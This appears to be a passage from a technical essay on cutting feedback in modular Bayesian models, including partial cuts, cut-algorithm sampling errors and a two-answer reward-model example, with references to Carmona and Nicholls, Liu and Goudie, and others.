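Coarsening would raise the standard error in that example to 0.14, which is large enough for the cut to matter. If the two answers have equal base probabilities and we fix the short answer's reward at zero, tilting by the estimated gap chooses the longer answer 88% of the time. With coarsening, the full posterior raises this to 95% and the cut lowers it to 82%. Coarsening therefore reduces the bias slightly when combined with the cut, but makes it worse under the full posterior.

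A designer also has to decide which module to trust. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) shows how to divide a complex model into modules, where the cut depends on their order of priority. One example combines a large health study that recorded exposure only indirectly with a small study that measured it properly, and gives priority to the small study.

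Cutting the feedback from answers to rewards prevents the answers from changing the reward estimated from the preference data. If the raters are biased, the cut preserves a wrong estimate. A more useful cut might separate a small set of expert comparisons from a large set of ordinary ones. The expert comparisons would determine the reward for quality, and the ordinary ones would then help estimate the raters' bias, as in the example with biased measurements. This could reduce objective error, which cutting feedback from answers cannot do when all plausible rewards share the bias.

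Cutting feedback also makes the reward estimate less precise. With 100 expert comparisons between two similar answers, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.2. At beta = 0.1, an error of that size changes the odds between the answers by a factor of 7.4. Discarding the ordinary comparisons completely may therefore be too cautious.

### Partial cuts

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, allow some feedback through. An influence parameter γ runs from 0 for the cut posterior to 1 for the full posterior. Their method has two stages:

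1. Learn phi from both modules, with the suspect module's likelihood raised to the power γ.
2. Discard the eta from this stage and draw a new one given phi, with the suspect module's likelihood at full strength.

One test of the method used simulated data with 25 unbiased measurements (standard deviation 2) and 50 biased ones (standard deviation 1). The true bias was 1, and its prior standard deviation was 0.5. From this set-up, we calculate that the expected squared error for phi is 0.16 under the cut and 0.20 under the full posterior. The best fixed weighting of the two datasets has an error of 0.14, because giving the biased data a little weight reduces random error by more than it adds in bias.

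Carmona and Nicholls chose γ by how well the model would predict new data. In 36% of 1,000 simulated datasets, the best value was strictly between 0 and 1. In a study of farming in ancient Mesopotamia, they chose 0.82. The Bayes factor in favor of the archaeologists' hypothesis was 117 at that value and 5.5 under the cut, which diluted the estimated effect.

The best value can also depend on what the statistician wants to predict. Carmona and Nicholls analysed data on human papillomavirus (HPV) infection and cervical cancer from 13 populations. A complete cut was best for predicting infections, while the full posterior was best for predicting cancer cases.

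Frazier and Nott propose a more direct version that raises the feedback term itself to the power γ. It gave similar results on the HPV data, but elsewhere the two versions can differ at the same γ. In the two-answer example, γ = 0.5 gives B 50% of the probability under Frazier and Nott's version and 18% under Carmona and Nicholls's.

Partial cuts are of little use for feedback from answers to rewards, because allowing some of it adds no evidence that could improve the estimate. They make more sense between expert and ordinary comparisons, where both datasets provide evidence. A designer could choose γ by how well the resulting reward predicts further expert choices.

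Weakening the suspect module may not be enough to stop the contamination. Frazier and Nott reanalysed the HPV data with a model that let the variance of the cancer counts be up to 150 times larger than in the original model, which is equivalent to raising the suspect module's likelihood to the power 1/150. Even then, the full posterior's estimates remained implausible under the cut posterior.

### When the cut algorithm samples the wrong distribution

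The statistics program WinBUGS includes a simple algorithm for cut models that alternates between updating phi from the trusted module and updating eta given the new phi. This algorithm can converge to the wrong distribution, as Liu and Goudie (2021) explain in *Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models*, citing Plummer (2015).

The algorithm is correct if each update of eta is an exact draw from its distribution given phi. But an ordinary MCMC update starts from the value of eta reached under the previous phi, and may move only part of the way towards the new distribution before phi changes again. Since updates of phi don't depend on eta in a cut model, later ones don't correct this lag.

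We can see the effect in the two-answer example. In each round, the algorithm draws theta from its posterior given D, then updates the answer with a number of MCMC steps, each proposing a fresh draw from the base model. The table shows how often the algorithm returns B after unlimited rounds.

| MCMC steps per draw of theta | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
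| Exact cut posterior | 10.2% |

With one step per draw, the algorithm returns B about a twentieth as often as it should. When B is the excellent answer, the base model proposes it only once in 100 steps on average, and theta has usually changed by then. Running more rounds estimates this wrong frequency more precisely but does not correct it. This is a sampling error because the declared target is the cut posterior.

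The standard remedy is nested MCMC, which runs a separate inner chain for every draw of phi and keeps only that chain's last value. Liu and Goudie note that the method is exact only as the inner chains become infinitely long. Carmona and Nicholls estimate that, with careful use of the samples, their nested method typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary Bayesian inference.

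Other methods approximate the cut posterior by optimisation. Yu, Nott and Smith (2023), in *Variational Inference for Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Models*, report that their method is about ten times faster than existing MCMC methods. Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, train a neural network that needs only draws of phi, not the trusted module's data or model. A developer could use this method with draws from someone else's reward posterior, but it works with continuous parameters and would need to be adapted for text.

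Where exact sampling is practical, returning a single answer from the cut posterior takes only one draw of theta and one exact sample from the tilted target for that theta. In the two-answer example, rejection sampling takes 99 draws on average to produce that exact sample when B is excellent and about one when B is worthless, for an overall average of 11.
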